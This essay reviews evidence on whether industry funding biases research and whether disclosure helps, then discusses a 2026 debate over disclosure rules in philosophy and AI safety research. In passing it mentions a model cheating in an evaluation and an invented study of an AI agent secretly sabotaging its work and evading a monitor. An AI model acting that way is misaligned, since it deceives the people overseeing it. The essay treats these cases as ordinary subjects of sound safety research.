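Readers who learn that a company paid for a study still have to decide how much less to trust it. Since the 1990s, medical researchers have examined whether company-funded studies report favourable results more often than other studies. Other researchers have run experiments on whether disclosure changes readers' minds, and on whether it makes people give worse advice. These questions are separate, because company money could slant results even if nobody read the funding statements, and readers could distrust sound studies.

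### Company money and favourable results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

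If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would find the same. Even if sponsorship explains the whole gap, nearly four in five of those 64 favourable results would have been favourable without it. A reader who ignores every company-funded study therefore loses a lot of good evidence.

The review has much weaker evidence about harms. Only four papers compared how often the results on harms favoured the sponsor's product, and the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93. This makes the review harder to apply to AI safety, where many studies look for harm.

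Poor methods did not explain why company-funded studies had better results. These studies were about as good as other studies at assigning patients at random, hiding the next patient's group from staff, keeping patients in the study and reporting all planned outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment.

These measures of quality cover how well a trial answers its question, but a sponsor can also choose a question likely to favour its product. A company could run a randomised, blinded and complete trial and still get a flattering result by comparing its new drug with a weak dose of an old one. It could also leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Lisa Bero, one of the review's authors, was concerned that no standard tool for judging studies counted company sponsorship as a risk of bias, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

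Some of the slant may come from how authors describe their results. Conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in company-funded studies as in other studies. If 90 of 100 other papers had conclusions that matched their results, about 75 of 100 company-funded papers would. Readers can check this by comparing a paper's conclusions with its tables, which works just as well for AI papers.

Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a little stronger than their evidence supports, because companies choose which trials to pay for and probably prefer to test drugs they already expect to work.

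*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared 409 trials that all had some company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The share was 92% for trials with a company employee among the authors and 79% for those without. It was 93% for trials that only company staff analysed and 87% for the rest, but this difference could be due to chance. Failed trials probably attract fewer citations, so these percentages are likely to be higher than for ordinary trials.

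The evidence is less clear outside clinical trials. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Review of industry-sponsored nutrition studies* (2016) reports that food companies' studies were 1.31 times as likely to have favourable conclusions, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.72). The estimate is almost the same as Cochrane's 1.34, so the nutrition review may have had too little data to reach significance.

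*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, a type of cholesterol drug, and found larger benefits in the independent studies. Yet 18 of 19 company-funded studies (95%) had conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones (75%). The company-funded studies may have found smaller benefits because companies want accurate animal results before they pay for expensive human trials. AI developers may have a similar reason to test a model honestly before release, even if their later public claims are too favourable.

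The figure of 1.27 itself shouldn't be applied to AI safety papers. A drug company nearly always wants a study to find that its drug works, but it is harder to say which result an AI developer wants. The developer may gain from a study that finds its model safe, and also from one that finds it alarmingly capable. Its safety researchers may build their reputations by finding flaws.

As in drug research, sponsors of AI research are free to choose the question. An AI researcher can choose the benchmark, the prompts and the rival models, much as a drug company chooses which drug to compare its own with. But outsiders can repeat a test on a public model fairly cheaply, whereas repeating a drug trial can take years.

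Most reports of clinical trials declare their funding, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, and this made it possible to compare the more than 8,000 trials in the Cochrane review by funding source. A similar review of AI papers would count some company-funded work as independent because the authors hadn't disclosed the funding, as often happens in social media research.

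Misclassifying company-funded papers as independent makes the effect of sponsorship look smaller. Suppose 64% of company-funded papers and 50% of independent papers are favourable, a ratio of 1.28. If a quarter of the papers classed as independent had undisclosed company funding, 53.5% of that group would be favourable and the ratio would fall to 1.20.

### Whether readers use disclosures

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues asked 503 American internists to read short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The 269 who took part each read three summaries. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, the summaries varied in the quality of the trial and in whether they named a large drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the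 US government's medical research agency) or no one as the funder.

The physicians were good at judging trial quality, and were most willing to prescribe the drugs from the best trials. But they rated company-funded trials as less rigorous than other trials of the same quality, had less confidence in their results and were less willing to prescribe the drugs.

People disagreed over whether physicians should trust a trial less because of who paid for it. Kesselheim and colleagues worried that physicians were discounting even large, well-designed trials for this reason, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published their study, also thought that physicians should judge a trial by the quality of the full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on one of the journal's blogs,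 defended the physicians, arguing that a trial can look excellent even though the company chose a weak comparison drug or never published its negative studies.

The Cochrane review, published five years later, supports the sceptical physicians. If company-funded trials have better results for reasons that the usual quality measures miss, it is rational to trust a good company-funded trial somewhat less than an equally good independent one.

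In other experiments, doctors reacted less to disclosure. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, disclosing company funding did not change how reliable or relevant they found a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

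In all these experiments, doctors judged short summaries that researchers had prepared for the experiment. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested disclosure during the ordinary review of full papers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where reviewers don't normally see authors' disclosures. For nearly four years, software sent the authors' ICMJE disclosures to about half of the reviewers. For each paper, it chose at random whether the first reviewer would get them, then alternated between sending and withholding them, so that reviewers with and without the disclosures scored the same papers.

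The disclosures made almost no difference to reviewers' scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who received them gave papers an average of 2.74, and the others gave 2.70. The confidence interval for the difference was −0.05 to 0.14, which rules out the difference of 0.4 that the journal's editors had said it would typically take to change their decision on a paper. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the scores were 2.96 with the disclosures and 2.85 without.

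Of the reviewers who received the information, 78% remembered seeing it, so most had not simply missed it. Most reviewers also strongly believed they could correct for a conflict of interest once they knew about it. Yet 81% of the 221 who answered a question about their written comments said the disclosure had not affected those comments at all.

#### Why the physicians reacted and the reviewers didn't

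The physicians knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding. They also saw different funders in quick succession, which made the funding hard to overlook. John and colleagues suggest that clinicians in such studies may express distrust of company money because they think that is the expected answer. John and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which each person saw only one summary, which made the purpose less obvious. It found no effect.

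A physician who sees only a short summary has little else to judge a study by, while a reviewer has the whole manuscript and may expect any bias to show up in the methods or tables. The Cochrane review suggests that this expectation is partly wrong.

The declared conflicts in the peer review trial were also often mild. Of the 525 papers with a conflict, only 115 had commercial funding, and 140 had government funding. Reviewers were asked whether the authors had significant conflicts of interest, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Even for papers with a declared conflict, the average answer was 2.11, so most reviewers evidently saw little to correct for.

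That can't be the whole explanation, because the 115 papers with commercial funding also scored nearly the same with the disclosures (2.88) as without them (2.85). The confidence interval for that difference was wider, from −0.24 to 0.30. John and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to compare types of funder reliably.

The reviewers had no instructions on how to respond to a disclosure, such as whether to recommend rejection, check the methods again or lower their score. Michael Callaham, the journal's editor-in-chief and a co-author of the trial, said that even experienced reviewers usually can't describe a specific and effective approach, according to Carnegie Mellon University. John and colleagues propose that editors bring in a methods expert or an extra reviewer for papers with serious conflicts.

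AI conferences would probably face the same problem. Showing funding statements to NeurIPS reviewers would probably change few scores unless the conference also told reviewers how to use the information.

Disclosure could still be useful in ways the trial didn't measure. Editors at the journal saw the disclosures for every paper, so the trial couldn't measure whether they used them. Researchers can also use disclosures to study thousands of papers at once, even if a reader of a single paper can't do much with them. Authors who know they will have to declare a payment may turn it down.

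### Whether disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also affect the person who makes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict of interest.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 147 students. Some guessed the value of the coins in jars, seeing each jar for only about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more if they guessed accurately. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent a written suggestion to a guesser.

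The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Some advisers were paid more when the guess of a jar's value was accurate, and others when it was high. For only some of the second group, a note under the advice disclosed how the adviser was paid.

| Advisers earned more if the guess was | Did the guesser know? | Average advice | Advice compared with the adviser's own private estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
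| Accurate | Yes | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High | No | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| High | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Disclosure raised the average advice by another $4, so to be no worse off, a guesser who knew about the conflict would have had to subtract $4 more from the advice than one who didn't.

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons for the extra exaggeration. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the guesser to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading people who "have been warned". Cain and colleagues tested both mechanisms in a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

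People may also be bad at ignoring a number once they have heard it. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students were warned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still moved towards the figure. This study deserves less weight than the others because Cain had not yet written it up separately when he described it in his dissertation.

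Sunita Sah repeated the main experiment from the 2011 paper and again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure. But according to *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, a FORRT page that tracks replications, both her study and the original found little or no evidence that disclosure affected the people who received the advice, for example by making their estimates less accurate. The effect on advisers therefore looks fairly well supported, but the harm to the people they advise is much less certain.

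#### When advisers can get caught

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss three experiments in which disclosure made advice better. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when advisers could build a reputation and their audience learned the right answers afterwards. Church and Kuang found less bias when the audience could punish bad advice. Sah found that disclosure helped where advisers had a strong professional norm of putting the client first.

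Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. In Koch and Schmidt's study, for example, advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, so advice outside it was plainly a lie. They argue that in real life an adviser with a conflict often believes the advice, and nobody can prove otherwise. The objection is good, though Cain is defending his own earlier work. He and Banker declared no conflicts of interest, even though ICMJE counts academic competition and intellectual beliefs as possible conflicts.

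In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make bias worse, and suggested that requiring disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Some claims about AI are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on a public model, so a developer that publishes an inflated score could be embarrassed. Disclosure seems unlikely to do much harm in that case. A developer's judgement that an unreleased model poses "very low" risk is more like the advice about the coin jars, because the developer has seen far more than its readers and a wide range of answers is defensible. If moral licensing happens in AI research, it will probably affect judgements like this more than test scores. But a scientist whose colleagues will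 read the paper is in a very different position from a student who can earn a few extra dollars from one stranger's guess.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving advice. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would suggest they thought the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when they could decide out of the adviser's sight. This is unlikely to matter much for publications, because someone reading a paper alone can disregard it without offending anyone. It could matter when a developer's scientist briefs a minister in person, and the minister might do better to decide after the scientist has left.

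## The dispute over requiring the same disclosures in AI research

In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosures like those in medicine. Their most immediate worry was money from AI companies. Amanda Askell works at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind, according to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, and other philosophers have grants, fellowships or consulting work from the industry. The letter covers only philosophy, but most of the arguments about it apply equally to AI safety research, which also depends on AI companies and has no standard disclosure practice.

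### What the letter asks for

An open letter asks all philosophy journals to make authors disclose any potential conflict of interest that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* quotes the letter's examples. The financial ones are paid employment, consulting, research funding and investments in relevant companies. The non-financial ones are current or former professional affiliations, unpaid writing or consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies.

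According to the newspaper *China Science Daily*, the letter proposes that journals give authors a standard checklist and publish the answers with the paper, because many philosophers have never had to report such things. It also urges journals to add disclosures to papers already published and to adopt a policy for authors who fail to disclose, including corrections or retractions where necessary. The letter had more than 200 signatures by mid-July.

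Free access to models is a useful example because evaluators often need it more than money. But the examples omit a company's right to review or block a paper, and agreements not to criticise a company. O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons for the letter in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, a post on a philosophy news site ("COI" stands for conflict of interest). One commenter asked how journals should handle researchers who sign non-disclosure agreements with companies, but nobody answered.

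### The argument from tobacco

Tobacco companies went on influencing research for decades after it was clear, by the middle of the twentieth century, that cigarettes caused lung cancer. O'Connor and Callender point out that many of the companies' methods broke no academic rule. A company can pay for honest research on questions that suit its interests. Tobacco companies funded studies of other causes of lung cancer, which diluted the evidence against cigarettes without changing any researcher's conclusions. Similarly, a soda company might fund research on exercise, and a social media company might fund research on how users, rather than platforms, spread misinformation.

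Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this process industrial selection. It can work even when researchers study the right question, because some honest studies miss a real harm by chance. If a product is harmful and a small study has an 80% chance of detecting the harm, about ten out of 50 such studies will find nothing. A company can publicise those ten and give the researchers who ran them more money without asking anyone to cheat.

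Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, wrote the most detailed criticism of the letter, *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, but accepts this part of the letter's argument. He suggests that an AI company might fund philosophers who argue that a world without work can still be meaningful, or who study other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons. He also notes that companies fund research on existential risk from AI itself, and that this may help them by making their technology look enormously powerful. If so, a company could benefit from a safety paper that sounds critical of it.

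The comparison with tobacco is limited because researchers already knew that cigarettes killed people, but they still disagree about how harmful AI is. This makes it harder to say which conclusions company money would be suppressing. O'Connor and Callender write that the fear of industry having captured AI ethics "may or may not be right". They describe a plausible way for money to skew philosophy, but they don't measure whether it has. Disclosures would make this much easier to measure, as they did for drug trials.

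### What journals have done since

A representative of *The Journal of Philosophy* replied to the post that its editors had received the letter and would consider it before reopening submissions, which the journal expected to do on 17 August 2026. The journal doesn't seem to have announced a decision. Daily Nous, the site that published the post, had no headlines in its journals section up to 1 December about a journal adopting the letter's proposals, although a journal could have changed its instructions to authors without publicity. The site did report in that section that a journal had banned AI-authored content after *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article largely written by an AI.

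A few philosophy journals had disclosure rules before the letter, so O'Connor and Callender exaggerate slightly when they call the field's norms "basically non-existent". *Philosophy of Science* requires authors to disclose restricted funding and other relevant ties. *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* asks authors, editors and reviewers to consider whether any undeclared arrangement would embarrass them if it came out after publication. This test could catch arrangements that most disclosure lists omit, such as an agreement not to criticise a former employer, but it works less well for people who aren't easily embarrassed.

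Letters like this one have sometimes worked elsewhere. *Nature*, for example, tightened its rules after scientists complained. More than two dozen scientists, including former editors of leading medical journals, wrote to *Science*, *PNAS* and 200 other journals, according to CSPI's *Scientists call on journals to disclose authors' conflicts of interest*. Researchers in intellectual property law proposed ten professional norms in an open letter, starting with disclosure of research funding (*concerns about research ethics in ip* (2016)). The main society for competition law scholars recently updated its 2018 disclosure policy, as Andy Shi reports in an interview with two members of the committee that drafted it.

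According to an article from the American Association of University Professors, academic scientists began to disclose their conflicts of interest publicly mainly because of journals. It therefore makes sense for philosophers who want such disclosure to try to persuade journals. AI safety researchers would also need to persuade conferences, forums and the companies themselves, because much of their work never appears in a journal.

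### Checking an argument on the page

Kumar considers an objection to requiring these disclosures for philosophical arguments. The objection is that readers of an experiment can't see whether the researchers dropped inconvenient data, but they can see the whole of a philosophical argument, and a grant from Anthropic doesn't make a sound argument unsound. He replies that the author still chooses which questions to ask, which objections to answer at length and how strong a conclusion to draw, and readers can't see the reasons for those choices.

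A philosopher with company funding might argue that it is acceptable to release a model even if a few people will misuse it. Each step of the argument could be valid even if the paper spends ten pages on weak objections and only a footnote on the strongest. A specialist would probably notice this imbalance, but a government adviser reading outside her field might not. The funding statement would at least give her a reason to look for a critic's reply. The same applies to a developer's written case that its model is safe, which combines argument and data.

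Another objection is that the rest of an author's life influences their views more than money does. Foster (2011) wrote that everything about an ethicist's life raises a potential conflict of interest, and that these influences probably shape their views more than money ever shaped a drug trial. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who works on technology ethics and signed the letter, commented on O'Connor and Callender's post that people could make a similar case for disclosing religion, politics and even voting records.

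O'Connor replied that industry is different because companies often get involved in research to protect a dangerous product, and so push the research systematically in one direction. Lin answered that churches and political parties can do this too. He's right that the difference is one of degree. A more practical reason to start with disclosing money and jobs is that other people can check them.

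### Bias from universities and foundations

Kumar supports disclosure but thinks the letter concentrates on the smaller bias. He says most philosophical work on AI is already critical and covers topics such as surveillance, biased algorithms, unemployment and environmental damage. He cites Peter Königs, who argues that professional incentives encourage such criticism. Journals are more likely to publish articles that criticise AI than articles that praise it, and philosophers win grants by describing ethical problems that need more research. AI also makes academics' jobs harder, because students use it to write essays, and it could make academics' skills less valuable. Kumar concludes that "a few industry-funded enthusiasts hardly skew the literature".

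Kumar's main example of a biased funder is the Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding in the United States and decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants. He cites a report in *The Atlantic* in which academics described twisting their research to fit. He would trust a Mellon-funded paper somewhat less, for the same reasons he would trust a company-funded one less. In *UnKoch My Philosophy Department*, Mich Ciurria argues that research projects funded by the Koch Foundation have a right-wing bias.

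Callender replied that a small amount of funded work can have large effects. The tobacco companies' strategy worked even though most of the money for research linking tobacco to lung cancer came from public and non-profit sources. A handful of people, including the physicist Fred Singer, greatly influenced climate change denial. A few convenient papers may be all a company needs, because lawmakers and the media don't read a whole literature and take the average.

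Kumar answered that professional and social incentives still distort philosophy more, and in the opposite direction. He and Callender could both be right, since a literature that leans against AI could still contain a few company-funded papers that strongly influence a parliamentary hearing. Neither offers a count of papers for and against AI.

Some recent evidence counts against Kumar's broader claim that ideology has captured the field. In October 2026 Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen reported on philosophy for a commission examining whether political goals had taken over humanities scholarship. Weinberg (2026), in *The Vanderbilt Report's Sub-Report on Philosophy*, says they called the discipline "generally healthy" in most of the respects that concerned the commission. This evidence is limited because both are philosophers judging their own field, and because politicisation isn't the same as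 hostility to AI.

None of this justifies exempting companies. Kumar wants disclosure of all external funding and notes that the letter also calls for it. His essay ends by naming a grant supported by the John Templeton Foundation. In AI safety, disclosing all external funding would include money from foundations that worry about AI catastrophes as well as money from developers. Journals don't need to ask authors whether their careers benefit from finding problems, because readers can assume this of nearly every researcher, but readers can't guess who holds a grant from OpenAI.

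### Travel, friends and old papers

Lin's main worry was the burden on authors. He said he probably couldn't work out who had paid for all his conference trips over the past 20 years. He wasn't sure whether a free trip to an AI conference should count, or whether the answer would change if the sponsor were Elon Musk, whom he has mostly criticised in his work.

O'Connor replied that professors in California already have to disclose such travel. Lin, who also teaches there, disagreed. He thought the rule covered only employees who make decisions for their university and trips that are part of a research grant. He also pointed out that neither *Science*'s policy nor *Nature*'s mentions travel. Callender said drug companies used to fly doctors to the Bahamas and Paris, until journals and universities responded with new policies. He would have similar suspicions about AI ethics conferences if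 they were all lavish events in Hawaii, open only to people who had never called for regulation. He doesn't think the line is fixed, and he expects each field to keep adjusting its rules.

A time limit would remove much of this burden. NeurIPS, which lists travel costs among its examples, asks only about the previous 36 months. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, suggested a register of interests that each author keeps up to date and cites in every paper. This would save authors from repeating themselves and let readers see how an author's ties had changed. AI researchers already do something similar when they list their jobs on OpenReview.

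Lin also feared that people could later use the information against authors. Treves (2024) proposes letting only editors see it, or printing a list of interests without saying whose they are. Readers of a paper with three authors could often guess whose interests were listed. When they couldn't, they wouldn't know whether an author who owns shares in a developer ran the analysis or only drew the charts, which matters a lot.

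Kumar thinks that requiring authors to disclose "close personal relationships" with company employees goes too far. In a field as small as AI safety, an author may have friends at every developer and not know which of them count as close. The medical editors' 2009 form had a clearer rule, which covered only a spouse and children under 18. That rule would miss some close friendships, but authors would know how to answer.

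He also objects to retroactive disclosure because it applies a norm that authors didn't know about when they submitted their papers. A journal could deal with this by inviting additions and stating that the authors had broken no rule. Kumar thinks a failure to disclose may deserve only a correction. The general practice at Cambridge University Press, which usually reserves retraction for articles with problems such as serious flaws, plagiarism or unethical research, supports this view. An undeclared consulting fee doesn't invalidate an argument. Retraction seems appropriate only if an author lied, or if the tie gives editors reason to doubt the data.

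### From disclosure to exclusion

Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosing this work. But he worried about O'Connor and Callender's remark that disclosure was "likely not the last" step needed. They had mentioned journals that refused tobacco-funded papers, and he asked whether they wanted the same for AI.

Callender replied, "We're just advocating for transparency, not disassociation." He thinks refusing an industry's money is right in special cases, such as tobacco and public health. He also mentioned measures between transparency and refusal. At the University of California, for example, researchers can accept tobacco money, but this triggers a special review.

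Kumar was not reassured, and asked why anyone who thinks AI companies are as harmful as tobacco companies would settle for disclosure. The letter's final paragraph says journals "may wish to do more than require disclosure", and some signatories may want a ban. Kumar also fears that colleagues would use the disclosures to identify and shun people with industry ties. He expects demands for stronger measures because he doubts that disclosure will have much effect. The experiments on readers give that doubt some support, since reviewers who saw authors' disclosures gave almost the same scores as those who didn't.

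A disclosure rule can last a long time without turning into a general ban on industry money. Medicine has required disclosure for decades, and its journals still publish many company-funded trials. PLOS refuses papers funded by tobacco companies but publishes work funded by other industries. Some academics do want bans, and Fossil Free Research's *Open Letter* calls on British and American universities to stop accepting fossil fuel companies' money for climate research. Informal exclusion is harder to rule out, but it doesn't depend on disclosure forms. When some computer scientists refused to review Google's papers in 2020, they needed only the affiliation to know which papers to refuse.

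### What is different about AI safety

Outsiders can rerun many AI experiments, especially on models that anyone can download. This weakens the case for disclosure, because a reader who can repeat a test has less need to know who paid for it. But repeating published tests won't reveal unfavourable results that a company withheld, and most readers have neither the time nor the computing power to repeat the tests.

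Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. A journal that followed the medical editors' 2001 statement would have refused METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had the right to block its publication. METR published its warning about the model's cheating along with OpenAI's terms, which was much more useful to readers than publishing nothing. AI venues therefore have good reason to require disclosure of such terms before they consider banning them.

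Mandatory disclosure could lead developers to give fewer evaluators access, though METR's experience suggests that it might not. METR described OpenAI's right of approval in November 2025, and OpenAI still worked with it on GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face investigation the following summer. But METR is unusually well known, and a developer might find it easier to drop a small university team.

Secrecy can also protect the public, as Delaney and colleagues point out. But a disclosure statement can leave out the dangerous details and say only that the developer removed two paragraphs for security reasons. Readers then have to trust that this was the real reason, unless an outsider has read the full text and agrees, as METR did for Anthropic's pilot sabotage report.

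In a small field where almost everyone has industry ties, long disclosure statements might become so routine that people stop reading them. Nearly all the AI ethics professors whose history Abdalla and Abdalla could establish had financial ties to technology companies. Non-profits have industry ties too. The Partnership on AI, which works on AI policy, got 53% of its revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

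Such ties are common but vary widely, from a free conference trip to $5 million in shares, so readers need to know the kind and rough size of each one. They also can't rely on bylines to find them. According to the Polish news report *Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają* (RMF24), the September 2026 paper on automated AI research had authors who signed in their own names, not for their employers. The report describes one of them, Dawn Song, as Meta's vice-president for AI research, but nobody in the byline lists Meta. If the report is right about her job, the authors included employees of four big AI companies, and the byline shows only three. ICMJE's rule on affiliations would allow this if Meta contributed nothing to the paper, so the tie would belong in a competing interests statement.

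### A model statement

Cambridge University Press gives authors a two-sentence sample statement that covers jobs, board seats, memberships and grants. The longer statement below also covers power over publication and limits on what the authors may say.

The people, organisations and sums in this example are invented. Three researchers have tested whether a monitoring system catches an AI agent that secretly sabotages its work. The agent runs on an unreleased model from a developer called Tarnbrook. Ana works for Tarnbrook, Ben left it in 2025 for a university, and Cara works for Larkfield, a non-profit evaluator. They submit their paper in November 2026.

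> Tarnbrook paid Ana's salary and gave the team free use of its model, worth about $60,000. Ben's university paid his salary. The Hollin Foundation, whose largest donor is an investor in Tarnbrook, paid for Cara's time. Ana works for Tarnbrook and owns shares in it worth over $1 million. Ben worked for Tarnbrook until March 2025 and still owns shares worth under $100,000. Cara works for Larkfield and owns no shares in AI developers. Larkfield takes no money from developers but needs their permission to test unreleased models. Tarnbrook had 30 days to read the draft and could remove confidential details, but it could not change the conclusions or block the paper. It removed two passages about the model's design and one about how to evade the monitor, none of which affected the results. Ben and Cara could see all the test logs, and Cara ran the analysis. All three of us must protect Tarnbrook's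 confidential information. Ben has also agreed not to criticise Tarnbrook, under an agreement that has no end date but exempts safety concerns. Ana and Cara have no such agreement.

The table shows how much of this the authors would already have to disclose in a journal that follows ICMJE or at NeurIPS.

| Information in the statement | ICMJE | NeurIPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free use of the model | Yes | Probably, as support for the work |
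| Hollin's grant | Yes | Yes |
| Hollin's donor | No | No |
| Ana's and Ben's shares | Yes, but not their value | Not named |
| Ben's old job | Only under the catch-all item | Yes |
| Tarnbrook's right to remove text | Yes | No |
| Access to the test logs | Yes | No |
| Ben's agreement not to criticise Tarnbrook | Not asked directly | Not asked directly |

Neither set of rules covers Hollin's donor, but an example from tobacco research shows why the donor matters. Times Higher Education's *Force researchers to declare tobacco funding, scholars say* describes nine papers by authors who received money from a foundation that Philip Morris funded. Only one of the papers explicitly named Philip Morris as the ultimate source.

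The philosophers' checklist would cover most of the first two paragraphs of the statement, including Ben's old job and the free use of the model. It probably wouldn't cover the last two unless a journal added questions about them. *Philosophy of Science* comes closest to doing this because it asks about "contractual" relationships, which could include Ben's agreement.

The authors could write down most of these facts in a few minutes, and none requires searching through 20 years of travel receipts. The hardest part would be getting Tarnbrook's permission to describe its review. Ana, Ben and Cara would need to ask for it before running the first test, while they could still withdraw.
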